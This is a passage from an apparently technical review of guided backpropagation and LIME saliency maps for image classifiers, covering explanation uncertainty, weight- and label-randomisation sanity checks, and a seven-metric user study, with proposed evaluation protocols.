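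Using the same altered copies for every network also reduces the seed's contribution to the spread, but the maps then share some of the sampling error. This shared error remains in the mean map but doesn't show up in the standard-deviation map, so the result looks more reliable than it is.

### A LIME run needs one fixed network

If dropout is left on, the network can change within a single LIME run. A GBP map uses the same random subset of units for its forward and backward passes. When LIME runs the network on a batch of perturbed images, standard dropout code draws a new subset for each image, so LIME fits its linear model to the outputs of about 1,000 different networks.

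This averages out much of the disagreement the user wanted to measure. Suppose the output varies across subsets with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 equally weighted copies, by the approximation from the previous section, this variation adds a standard deviation of only about 0.006 to each coefficient. Two LIME runs would then look similar even if the subnetworks had quite different maps.

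To explain one sampled network, the software has to use the same subset for every query and draw a new one only for the next run. Flipout needs the same precaution because it also varies the weights within a batch. The 2024 paper doesn't report whether its LIME runs did this. If they redrew the network at every query, that would lower LIME's spread under dropout as a measure of disagreement between networks, while seed variance would raise it. An ensemble avoids the redrawing problem because each trained network stays fixed.

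The paper also doesn't state the number of versions, which affects how precise the estimate is. If the attributions follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation with five networks runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The formula that divides by $T$ also underestimates the variance by a fifth, on average, when $T$ is 5. Dividing by $T-1$ corrects this.

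### What other studies measure

Several studies estimate only one of the two terms. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack et al., 2021) uses Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that give each feature an interval as well as a coefficient. The interval measures the uncertainty in explaining one given model, so it can be narrow even if retraining the model would give a completely different explanation.

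Wickstrøm and colleagues combined Monte Carlo dropout with guided backpropagation (GBP) before Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro tested the other combinations. All of the spread in the GBP explanations comes from the sampled networks.

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, added Gaussian noise to a network's weights and measured how much the explanations changed. They tested five explanation methods, including guided backpropagation but not LIME, on handwritten digits and a table of cars' fuel consumption. For every method, the variance of the explanations grew in proportion to the variance of the weight noise, as a linear approximation predicts.

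This regular behaviour may partly reflect the design. The noise affected only the last layer's weights, so it did not change the hidden activations or which ReLUs were on. Separately trained networks differ in all their layers, so noise in the last layer is a limited substitute for an ensemble, although Chiaburu and colleagues regard their weight noise as an approximation of retraining.

With the noise added to the input instead, GBP behaved less regularly. Small disturbances left its map unchanged on the car data, but on the digits the variance stayed equally high however small the noise became. This input-stability result shows that a method's spread under one kind of disturbance doesn't predict its spread under another.

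Their measure of spread avoids the CV's trouble with near-zero means by dividing by the size of the whole map. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the explanations and $e$ is the original map with $m$ values, it is

$$\mathrm{MUE} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{m\,\|e\|^2}$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ adds up the variances of all the values. Because $\|e\|^2$ is also a sum over all the values, dividing by $m$ as well gives larger maps lower, and so better, scores. If every value has the same size and a relative standard deviation of 20%, a map of 784 pixels scores 0.00005 and a map of 60 patches scores 0.0007. This doesn't affect the paper's own comparisons, where all maps of a dataset have the same size, but it would make GBP look 13 times better than LIME only because its map has more values. Leaving out $m$ removes this bias.

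Chiaburu and colleagues mention that LIME and KernelSHAP also show a spread that doesn't shrink as the disturbance gets smaller, which they attribute to irreducible sampling noise. This noise is irreducible only if the number of altered copies and averaged runs is fixed, because the variance formula shows that increasing either would reduce it.

### A warning about stochastic explainers

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) treat the variance of explanations as a map of the features that make the prediction uncertain. They warn that this requires an explanation method that is linear in the prediction and whose attributions add up to the output. The approach fails for stochastic methods such as LIME, because part of the variance comes from the explainer.

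Their experiment on wine quality, with 11 features, shows how large the effect can be. They recomputed each variance map with new random seeds and compared the results. The table gives the values for Monte Carlo dropout.

| | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variance map | 1.70 | 2.36 |
| Cosine similarity between repeats | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| Spearman correlation between repeats | 0.967 | 0.128 |

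LIME appears nearly as repeatable as integrated gradients when measured by cosine similarity, but the Spearman correlation suggests that its ranking of features is almost random. LIME's entropy is close to 2.40, the maximum for 11 features, so it gave almost the same variance to every feature. The two measures disagree because nearly flat maps have a high cosine similarity even though the order of their nearly equal values changes from one repeat to the next.

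Sampling noise would produce a roughly flat map, since the approximation from the previous section gives every coefficient the same variance across seeds. The new seeds also changed the dropout, but integrated gradients kept their ranking under the same change, so most of LIME's instability here probably came from its own sampling. DropConnect gave similar correlations, 0.115 for LIME and 0.975 for integrated gradients.

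Schiller and colleagues didn't test GBP. It would be repeatable for a fixed set of networks, but it would fail their conditions because the values in a GBP map don't add up to the output. In the ensemble with $c$ equal to 1, 2 and 3, the output varies but the GBP variance is zero for both inputs, so the variance map couldn't show where the uncertainty comes from.

*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) maps the regions where a network lacks evidence and, separately, the regions where its evidence supports competing classes. These maps could show that the network is unsure about a heron because reeds cover its beak, but not whether a retrained network would get the same explanation.

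### A protocol for comparing GBP and LIME

1. Train about ten networks from different random weights and check that their accuracy is similar. Ensembles are preferable to dropout because each LIME run then explains a fixed network, and they also seem to pass the sanity checks in a later section with both methods.

2. Use many photographs, and explain the same logit in every network, even if one of them predicts another class. Record how much the logit and the class probability vary across the networks.

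3. For each network and photograph, compute one GBP map and two LIME maps with independent seeds, on the same patches throughout. At 4.4 seconds per LIME map, this takes about a minute and a half per photograph, or two and a half hours for 100. Pool the GBP maps over the patches with their signs.

4. Divide each map by its overall size, unless differences in strength between networks are of interest. One network may have logits twice as large as another's and rank every patch the same way. For LIME, divide both runs on a network by the size of their average.

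5. Estimate LIME's between-network variance from the covariance of the two runs, and compare that with GBP's variance. Report the total variance of a single LIME run as well, since that is what a user who runs LIME once will get.

6. Summarise each photograph by adding up the variances over its patches, taking the square root and dividing by the size of the mean map. Show a CV only for patches whose mean is clearly different from zero, and divide by its absolute value.

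7. Compare the two methods photograph by photograph, with an interval for the average difference. Resample the networks as well as the photographs to compute it, because all the photographs share the same ten networks.

8. Check photographs on which the networks' outputs differ a lot but the GBP maps hardly do. Computing the plain gradient for these shows whether the guided rule has hidden a difference between the networks.

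## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

Ten networks may give the same guided backpropagation (GBP) map of a heron because they learned the same thing, or because the map hardly depends on what they learned. Randomisation tests help to distinguish these cases by erasing what a network has learned and recomputing the map for the same photograph. If the map explains the trained network, it should change. This is only a minimum condition for fidelity, since many wrong maps also change.

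### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two such tests. One of them, weight randomisation, replaces trained weights with random ones. They randomised the layers in order, from the one that produces the logits down to the one nearest the input image, and compared the map with the original after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained.

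Label randomisation shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained these networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Because the labels are arbitrary, a network can only memorise the individual images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones.

For ImageNet they used Inception v3 and randomised its weights in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They measured similarity with Spearman correlation, using both signed and absolute values. For ImageNet they also used structural similarity (SSIM) and a correlation between histograms of edge directions. Two maps of pure noise scored at most 0.08 on any of these measures.

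The GBP maps barely changed at any step, even when no trained weights remained. On an X-ray of a child's hand, the maps from a trained and a fully random network were virtually indistinguishable. The plain gradient maps did change. The integrated gradients maps still looked like the originals because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which leaves the photograph visible, but their signed rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

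Training the network on shuffled labels visibly changed the GBP maps. They still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily accept them as explanations even though the network had only memorised its training set.

The first dispute was about the treatment of signs. An earlier, shorter paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had made the broader claim that random networks give explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly replied that integrated gradients pass the test if the maps keep their signs. The longer paper therefore reports rank correlations with and without signs. This resolves the dispute for integrated gradients, but GBP still fails.

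### Starting from the output or from the input

A short calculation shows why GBP maps depend so little on the output layer. In the one-layer network from Nie and colleagues' proof, GBP multiplies each filter that responded to a patch by its output weight, then adds up the results, leaving out filters with negative weights. Suppose 100 filters of equal length respond, and the average cosine between two of them is 0.1. If we draw the output weights twice from a normal distribution with mean zero, the cosine between the two GBP maps is about 0.84. For the plain gradient, which keeps the negative weights, the cosine is about 0.

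Replacing the filters near the input affects the map more directly, because the map consists of those filters. In the two-input network at $x = (2, 1)$, the GBP map is (1, 1). Replacing the first hidden unit's input weights, (1, 1), with (−0.5, 2) changes the map to (−0.5, 2).

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared randomising layers from the output back with randomising them from the input forward, on ImageNet with a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy fell to chance level after the first randomised layer. GBP maps seemed almost unaffected when the randomisation started at the output, but changed more when it started at the input. The maps of every other method also changed more when it started at the input, and the ranking of the methods changed only slightly between the two orders.

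Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the surface of the pond, the layers above cannot either, so the pond should stay dark on the map. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives two groups with equal numbers of activations, one group ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, randomising one layer can leave much of the logit intact.

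These arguments justify some similarity between the maps, but they don't establish how much. After randomisation, the "heron" logit is no longer related to herons. A nearly unchanged map may correctly show which regions drive both the old and the new output, but it can't show what made the trained network classify the image as a heron rather than a crane.

The order of randomisation does not explain everything either. Both orders end with a fully randomised network, and Adebayo and colleagues found that GBP maps barely changed even then. They also found little change when they randomised any single layer, whether near the output or the input. Nie and colleagues' theory could explain this, because it predicts that random filters also reproduce the photograph if there are enough of them. The size of the network and the way each study scaled and compared its maps may therefore matter as much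 as the order.

### Noise gets a good score

The test rewards low similarity, and noise has very low similarity to anything. If two windows of a map have uncorrelated values, with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the variance part of SSIM reduces to

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}$$

With the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009 and standard deviations of 0.1, this is 0.04. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, a map with zero covariance has the best expected score. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore score almost perfectly. The plain gradient is noisy, so part of its advantage over GBP may come from the noise.

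Binder and colleagues also found that the ranking reversed in a different kind of test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-rated regions of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how the class score fell. GBP did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This is weaker support for GBP than it seems, because blurring only affects regions with fine detail, which GBP highlights, so an edge detector might also do well.

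They conclude that the randomisation test should be used only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. Later work doesn't always follow this advice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises from the output, finds low correlations, and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although noise would also have given low correlations.

Hedström and colleagues propose two fixes. One is to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it. Gradient-based methods then score worse, while GBP hardly changes. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrinks from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of that difference.

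The other repair avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much it rises when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

GBP ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this score. But a histogram doesn't record where in the map the values are. If randomisation moved all the bright pixels from the heron to the reeds, the score would be zero, the same as for an edge detector. Random maps usually get a low score, as they should, but in some settings established methods scored even lower.

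All ten methods in the study, including GBP, changed at least a little under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues count them all as passing the yes-or-no version of the test. That version is very lenient, because a small change is enough to pass and pure noise passes easily.

### Tasks on which GBP passes

An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background, so a random network might respond to the digit, as a trained one should. Their saliency maps can then look alike even if the explanation method is working properly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ImageNet has a similar problem because most of its photographs show a single object near the centre.

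They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image combines two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. The fine-tuned network's GBP map marked only the espresso, while the maps of a random network, and of the same network before fine-tuning, marked both objects. The plain gradient did the same, so they see no reason in this test to prefer either method.

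They show example maps and judge them by eye, but the effect is as hoped and refutes any claim that GBP maps never depend on training. The result doesn't help someone with an ordinary heron photograph, because the earlier failures are closer to that case. *HINT* (2022) gives related evidence for GBP from a network's hidden layers. The regions it found there focused more on a bird's beak and tail when fewer layers were random. The usual pixel map wouldn't show this.

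### GBP with dropout

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, by Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, extends both tests to explanations sampled from several versions of a network. The standard deviation across the samples should rise when the weights are randomised and be higher after training on shuffled labels. They randomise the weights starting from the input side.

The study tested GBP and integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network with dropout. It used SSIM to compare the maps before and after randomising the network's weights. The SSIM of the mean GBP map fell to about 0.1 as more weights were randomised, and the study concludes that both methods pass.

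| Method | SSIM of the mean maps | SSIM of the standard-deviation maps |
|---|---|---|
| GBP | 0.252 | 0.510 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |

GBP passes here although it failed in 2018, likely because the layers are randomized starting from the input side. The network's small size may also help, since it probably has too few filters for random ones to reproduce the photograph well. The criterion is also different, because GBP passes here if its maps change, even if they still outline the object.

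But a fall in SSIM shows only that a map changed, not that the standard deviation rose, which was the stated criterion. In the example for integrated gradients, the standard-deviation map became almost blank as the weights became random, which looks like a failure by that criterion. Faint maps also inflate SSIM. If the standard deviations in the formula above are 0.01 instead of 0.1, two unrelated windows get 0.82. Unless the maps were rescaled first, 0.894 may be a poor measure of how similar they were.

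Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye compare these values with a theoretical maximum of 1, which is the wrong baseline. Maps from two batches of dropout samples from one network, or from two networks trained on correct labels, would also score below 1. The maps from Ye and Farnia's two correctly trained networks had an SSIM of 0.163. That result comes from different data and another method, but it suggests that retraining alone could produce the value of 0.252.

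For LIME, the study has only tabular results, from the California Housing data. There it compares the standard deviations directly.

| Dataset | Sampling method | GBP, random weights | GBP, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | Pass | Pass | Not tested | Not tested |
| California Housing | Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
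| California Housing | DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| California Housing | Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| California Housing | Ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The paper's statements about these results conflict. According to the abstract, ensembles consistently pass with GBP, integrated gradients and LIME, but the results table has no entry for ensembles with integrated gradients. According to the closing summary, dropout and ensembles always pass with all three methods, but the table shows two failures for dropout. The bar chart captions agree with the table, so the table and captions are the better guide. They support the narrower claim that ensembles passed both tests with GBP and LIME on one tabular dataset.

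Some of the failures may come from the criterion, because random weights can make all the attributions smaller and so reduce their spread. If a feature's attribution goes from a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its sign now varies between the sampled networks, even though the standard deviation has halved. This could be why the spread under Flipout consistently fell as more layers became random. Dividing the spread by the size of the whole map, both before and after randomisation, would remove the effect.

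### What LIME should do

LIME uses only the network's outputs, so randomizing the weights can change its map only by changing those outputs. A random network is very unlikely to give the same map as the trained one, because it would have to reproduce the average effects of dozens of image patches on the trained network's output. LIME also can't copy the photograph through the network's filters, as guided backpropagation does, because it has no access to them.

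LIME maps are additive, so if a skip connection preserves part of the heron logit, that part's map should remain in the total map. The patch borders also remain, so comparing maps by pixel-by-pixel SSIM or edge direction could make LIME look insensitive to the weights. Comparing the coefficients on fixed patches avoids this problem. It is also better to explain the logit than the probability, because a random network spreads probability thinly over all the classes.

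LIME's random seed causes the opposite error. If a tester runs LIME once before randomising the model's weights and once after, the seed alone makes the two maps less similar, which looks like sensitivity to the weights. LIME therefore appears to do better on this test when it draws fewer perturbed copies of the input, because its maps vary more between runs.

The remedy is to measure the effect of the seed on its own. Let $r_{\text{trained}}$ be the correlation between two LIME runs on the trained network, $r_{\text{random}}$ the same for the randomised network, and $r_{\text{cross}}$ the correlation between a run on one and a run on the other. Independent seed noise adds variance to each map but no covariance, so the correlation without the noise is approximately

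$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{trained}}\; r_{\text{random}}}}$$

The LIME values in the next table are invented, and assume that runs on the two networks are equally repeatable.

| Explanation | Two runs, same network | Trained against random network | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, few copies | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| LIME, many copies | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Edge detector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
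| Random numbers | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

When LIME uses few perturbed copies of the input, a correlation of 0.45 between the trained and randomized models' maps looks like a large change, but nearly all of it comes from the random seed. The map does depend on the weights when LIME uses many copies. A map of random numbers would pass the ordinary test perfectly, because it would change when the weights were randomized. The control reruns the method on the same model with a new seed, and would show that the random map changes just as much when the weights stay the same.

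Image experiments with similar methods give some indirect evidence that LIME's maps depend on the trained model. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) tests S-RISE, a black-box method, by loading weights from networks trained for unrelated tasks, and its maps turn into nonsense. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), the maps of every method compared degrade completely when all the weights are random. Both papers judge the maps by eye, but nonsense caused by the weights looks much like nonsense caused by too few samples. Sriram and Conati tested LIME itself on photographs by randomising the network's layers, but the correlations they report between methods don't show how much of the change in LIME's maps came from the random seed.

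### A test with a seed-only control

1. Use the same photographs, patches and logit throughout. Pool the GBP maps over LIME's patches, keep the signs, and compare maps by their Pearson correlation across patches. Repeat the comparison for GBP without pooling, since pooling can hide changes in fine detail.

2. Before changing any weights, run LIME twice on the trained network with independent seeds. If the two maps correlate poorly, draw more copies. GBP needs no such control on a fixed network. With dropout, compute the mean GBP map from two separate batches of samples.

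3. Randomise the weights from the output side and, separately, from the input side. At each stage, compute one GBP map and two LIME maps with new seeds, and check how far the logits on the altered copies still correlate with the original ones. If they correlate strongly, a faithful LIME map should not change much.

4. Correct the LIME correlations with the formula above. If two runs on the randomised network hardly correlate, the corrected value is unreliable, and more copies are needed before drawing a conclusion.

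5. Repeat the full randomisation with several sets of random weights, because a single draw may resemble the trained network by chance. Include an edge detector and a map of random numbers as reference points.

6. For shuffled labels, also train a network on the correct labels from new starting weights. Only a change larger than the one between the two correctly trained networks is evidence that the map depends on the labels.

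7. Report whether each method's map changed by more than its control, with an interval over the photographs. Don't treat the size of the change as a measure of quality.

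## A direct comparison on seven metrics and with users

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared guided backpropagation (GBP), LIME and a third method, Grad-CAM, on seven metrics and in an experiment with about 170 people. GBP scored better than LIME on five metrics, but people who saw its maps were not significantly better at judging the network. Some of the scores also depend on how fine-grained a map is, so GBP's lead is weaker evidence of fidelity than it looks.

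### The experiment

The network was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and the study used 12 randomly chosen classes. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps. They estimated what percentage of the class's images the network classifies correctly, then predicted whether it had classified each of six more images correctly. Each participant saw maps from only one method.

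Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up to produce a coarse heatmap. In a ResNet50 with the usual input size, that layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so a Grad-CAM map has about as little detail as a LIME map with 60 patches.

The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps. The final sample is 168 in the text but 166 in the abstract and results tables. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues registered the prediction that GBP would do best with users, reasoning that human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later replaced the prediction with open questions because the literature on edges was more mixed than they had thought.

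### The seven scores

| Metric | Better if | GBP | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Lower | 0.069 | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.830 | 0.486 | 0.734 |
| Sparseness | Higher (the paper has lower) | 0.808 | 0.556 | 0.428 |
| Entropy | Lower | 9.30 | 10.11 | 10.49 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Energy pointing game | Higher | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

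These are averages over the 36 photographs whose maps the participants saw. The paper gives no measure of spread, so small gaps may be due to chance. If the pointing-game score varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, each average would have a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the gap between GBP and LIME.

### Deletion and insertion

*Deletion* blacks out pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under the class-probability curve. If the probability stayed near 1 and then collapsed all at once, the scores would correspond to a collapse after about 7% of the pixels for GBP and about 13% for LIME. In a 224 × 224 photograph, that is about 3,400 pixels for GBP and eight of 60 patches for LIME.

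Part of this advantage is legitimate, because GBP can pick out single pixels while LIME has to take whole patches, including pixels that don't matter. But GBP's highest values lie mostly along edges, so deleting them covers the heron with thin black lines and dots. Photographs rarely contain such a pattern, and the network may stop recognizing the heron because of the new texture rather than the missing pixels. Deleting LIME's top patches leaves a few black areas and the rest of the bird intact. A test could delete the same number of pixels along lines from an edge detector. If the probability fell just as fast, GBP's score would not be evidence that GBP finds what the network uses.

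*Insertion* here starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Restoring a patch brings back a sharp, natural-looking piece of the heron, while restoring GBP's top pixels only adds fine lines to the blur. The smoothest maps did best, with Grad-CAM first, LIME second and GBP last.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) tested how much deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. It used a ResNet50 on ImageNet, more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacements, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement, so guided backpropagation, which leads when the replacement is black, might not lead when it is grey or noise.

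They find part of the problem even in linear models, where the best ranking of the pixels depends on what replaces them. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $x = (0.1, 0.9)$, setting the first pixel to black changes the output by 0.3 and setting the second to black changes it by 0.9, so the second matters more. Adding noise with the same average to each pixel changes the output in proportion to the weights, 3 and 1, so the first matters more. GBP returns the weights for this model, while LIME with a black fill and no penalty returns 0.3 and 0.9. Deletion to black would therefore favour LIME here, so GBP's better score in the user study probably has another cause, such as its finer resolution or the effect of scattered black pixels.

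The insertion ranking was more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of reliability. They used the network's features to measure how far each altered image was from the training images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. This makes sense because most of the area under the deletion curve accumulates before the probability collapses, when few pixels are missing. Unnatural images therefore seem to affect insertion, where GBP lost, more than deletion, where it won. However, the result is an average over many replacements and doesn't rule out that scattered black pixels distort the network's predictions in the first few steps.

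### Monotonicity

Kares and colleagues describe *monotonicity* as the correlation between the map's values and the class probability as pixels are inserted. The work they cite defines it differently. According to the documentation of AIX360, the toolkit from that work, the metric tests whether the model's performance rises with each feature added, in order from least to most important. The PyPI description of the Quantus toolkit lists this metric and a second one, a Spearman correlation between the size of the attributions and the uncertainty in the estimated probability.

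The study probably used the correlation rather than a pass-or-fail score. Averaging pass-or-fail results over the 36 maps would give a multiple of 1/36, and neither 0.830 nor 0.486 matches such a multiple after rounding. A rank correlation may put LIME at a disadvantage, because all the pixels in a patch are tied. Pooling the GBP maps over LIME's patches before computing the score would show how much of the large gap comes from these ties.

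### Sparseness and entropy

The paper marks lower *sparseness* as better, so Grad-CAM ranks first. But its code came from Quantus, whose documentation defines sparseness as the Gini index of the absolute attributions and marks higher values as better. Documentation from deel-ai gives the same definition and direction, so the paper has the direction reversed. The error may come from *Quantus*, where Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) mark complexity metrics as lower-is-better in general but warn that there are exceptions.

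The entropy scores support the correction. GBP has the lowest entropy and the highest Gini index, while Grad-CAM has the highest entropy and the lowest Gini index, so both metrics rank the three methods in the same order of concentration. With the arrow corrected, GBP scores best on five metrics instead of four, and Grad-CAM scores best only on insertion.

With natural logarithms and maps of 224 × 224 pixels, GBP's entropy equals that of a map spread evenly over about 10,900 of the 50,176 pixels. LIME's equals that of a map spread evenly over about 24,700, roughly half the photograph. GBP maps are more concentrated, though not necessarily on the right pixels.

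LIME's entropy also suggests that participants may have judged different maps from the ones used to compute the metrics. In a photograph with 60 equal patches, the five that the official code displays by default cover about 4,200 pixels, so their entropy can be at most 8.3. The measured entropy was 10.11, so the metrics were probably computed from all the coefficients, while participants saw a picture with only the important segments highlighted.

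### Average sensitivity and the pointing game

LIME did better than GBP on *average sensitivity*, which measures how much a saliency map changes when noise is added to the input. If LIME used a new random seed for each noisy copy of the photograph, its score also includes its run-to-run variation, which would make its lead more impressive.

The comparison is only fair if the maps are on the same scale. The code in the Quantus documentation leaves maps unscaled by default, but the description below it gives the opposite default. Kares and colleagues don't report which setting they used. The scores also probably don't measure change relative to the size of the original map. If they did, GBP's score of 1.67 would mean that noise had made its maps larger as well as completely different, because two unrelated maps of equal size differ by about 1.41 on that scale. By default, the code also keeps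 noisy copies on which the network changes its prediction, and a change in the map may be justified in those cases.

The *energy pointing game* measures localisation as the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside boxes people have drawn around the object. GBP scored 0.44 and LIME 0.41. A map with attribution spread evenly would score the share of the photograph that the boxes cover. If that were 40%, all three methods would score close to an even map. A high score also doesn't necessarily show that a map is faithful, because if the network recognises herons by the water around them, a faithful map should score badly.

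Kares and colleagues suggest that GBP may be better for regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The scores are too weak to support that advice, because none of the seven metrics tests whether a map depends on what the network learned. GBP maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an ImageNet network.

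### How people did with the maps

Participants rated their trust and satisfaction on five-point scales. The group averages below are calculated from the study's regression estimates, and the last column compares GBP with LIME.

| Measure | GBP | LIME | Grad-CAM | *p*, GBP against LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps | 3.34 | 3.41 | 3.35 | .63 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.19 | 3.27 | 3.22 | .67 |
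| Trustworthiness of the classifier | 3.67 | 3.56 | 3.74 | .36 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.91 | 3.87 | 3.98 | .71 |
| Error in accuracy estimates (percentage points) | 20.3 | 21.3 | 18.1 | .27 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 39% | 40% | 37% | .28 |

GBP and LIME did not differ significantly on any measure, but this doesn't show that they are equally useful. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy estimates runs from about 0.8 points in LIME's favour to 2.9 points in GBP's. If the true effect were as small as the observed one (0.2 standard deviations), a study with about 55 people per group would detect it less than one time in five. Detecting it reliably would take about 390 people per group.

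Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy better than LIME users and GBP users did. The difference from LIME is fairly clear (*p* < .01), but the difference from GBP (*p* = .03) would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three pairs of groups. On single images, Grad-CAM users made significantly fewer errors than LIME users, but not significantly fewer than GBP users.

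How the maps were presented may explain some of this. Grad-CAM's heatmap lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was only faintly visible, and GBP's map had no photograph behind it. All groups saw the original photographs above the maps, but GBP users had to match the lines to the photograph themselves. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this could have helped the Grad-CAM group. A fairer test would show all three maps over the same background.

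The instructions may matter even more. They told participants that a classifier is probably working well if the map highlights the animal's distinctive features, and may be performing poorly if it highlights something else. Participants had to answer a question about this rule correctly to take part. But a network can classify herons correctly by the water around them, and GBP tends to outline the bird whichever class it explains. The experiment therefore measures how well people apply a rule that is sometimes wrong, and GBP maps are likely to give them misplaced confidence.

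The study had no group without maps, so it is also unclear whether any of the maps helped. A ResNet50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet's validation images correctly. If the six test images per class were a random sample, a participant who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would be wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 37–40% in the study. A group shown the output of an edge detector would also have helped test whether GBP users learned anything beyond what the photographs already contained.

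### Whether the metrics predict what people learn

Kares and colleagues also tested, for each method, whether a metric's score on a trial was related to the error in participants' accuracy estimates. Better (lower) deletion scores went with smaller errors for both GBP and LIME. For GBP, a deletion score 0.05 lower went with an error about 2.2 points smaller. Other results were the opposite of what the researchers expected. For GBP, higher monotonicity went with larger errors. For LIME, better insertion scores went with larger errors, and maps that were more sensitive to noise went with smaller errors.

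The reversed arrow also affects these results. The paper calls the sparseness results surprising because higher values went with smaller errors for GBP and LIME. If higher values mean more concentrated maps, that is the expected direction. Seven of the 12 significant relationships then go in the expected direction, rather than five. This weakens the paper's claim that most of the metrics are inversely related to human understanding.

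Even the corrected results are fragile. Every participant in a group saw the same 12 classes, so each metric had only 12 different values per method, however many people took part. The statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between classes, so the *p*-values are probably too small. One class with unusually low accuracy could also affect the results for several metrics at once. The instructions told people to look for maps that highlight the object, which may explain the link between the pointing game and accurate estimates for GBP and Grad-CAM.

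### Other studies with users

Earlier work gives some support to the result for Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues report that Morrison and colleagues (2023) found Grad-CAM helped people more than LIME did in a game. They also report that Khadivpour and colleagues (2022) found similar accuracy for the two methods, but with only 20 participants. Neither comparison included GBP.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a limitation similar to that of these three methods in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that sends a signal back through the network. The maps helped participants notice some of the features the network responds to, but were of very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

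Lu et al. (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, included GBP and Grad-CAM in a different kind of test, which gradually reveals an image to crowd workers. Maps that help a person recognise the object seem likely to score well on this test, so GBP's outlines could do well even if the network had relied on the background.
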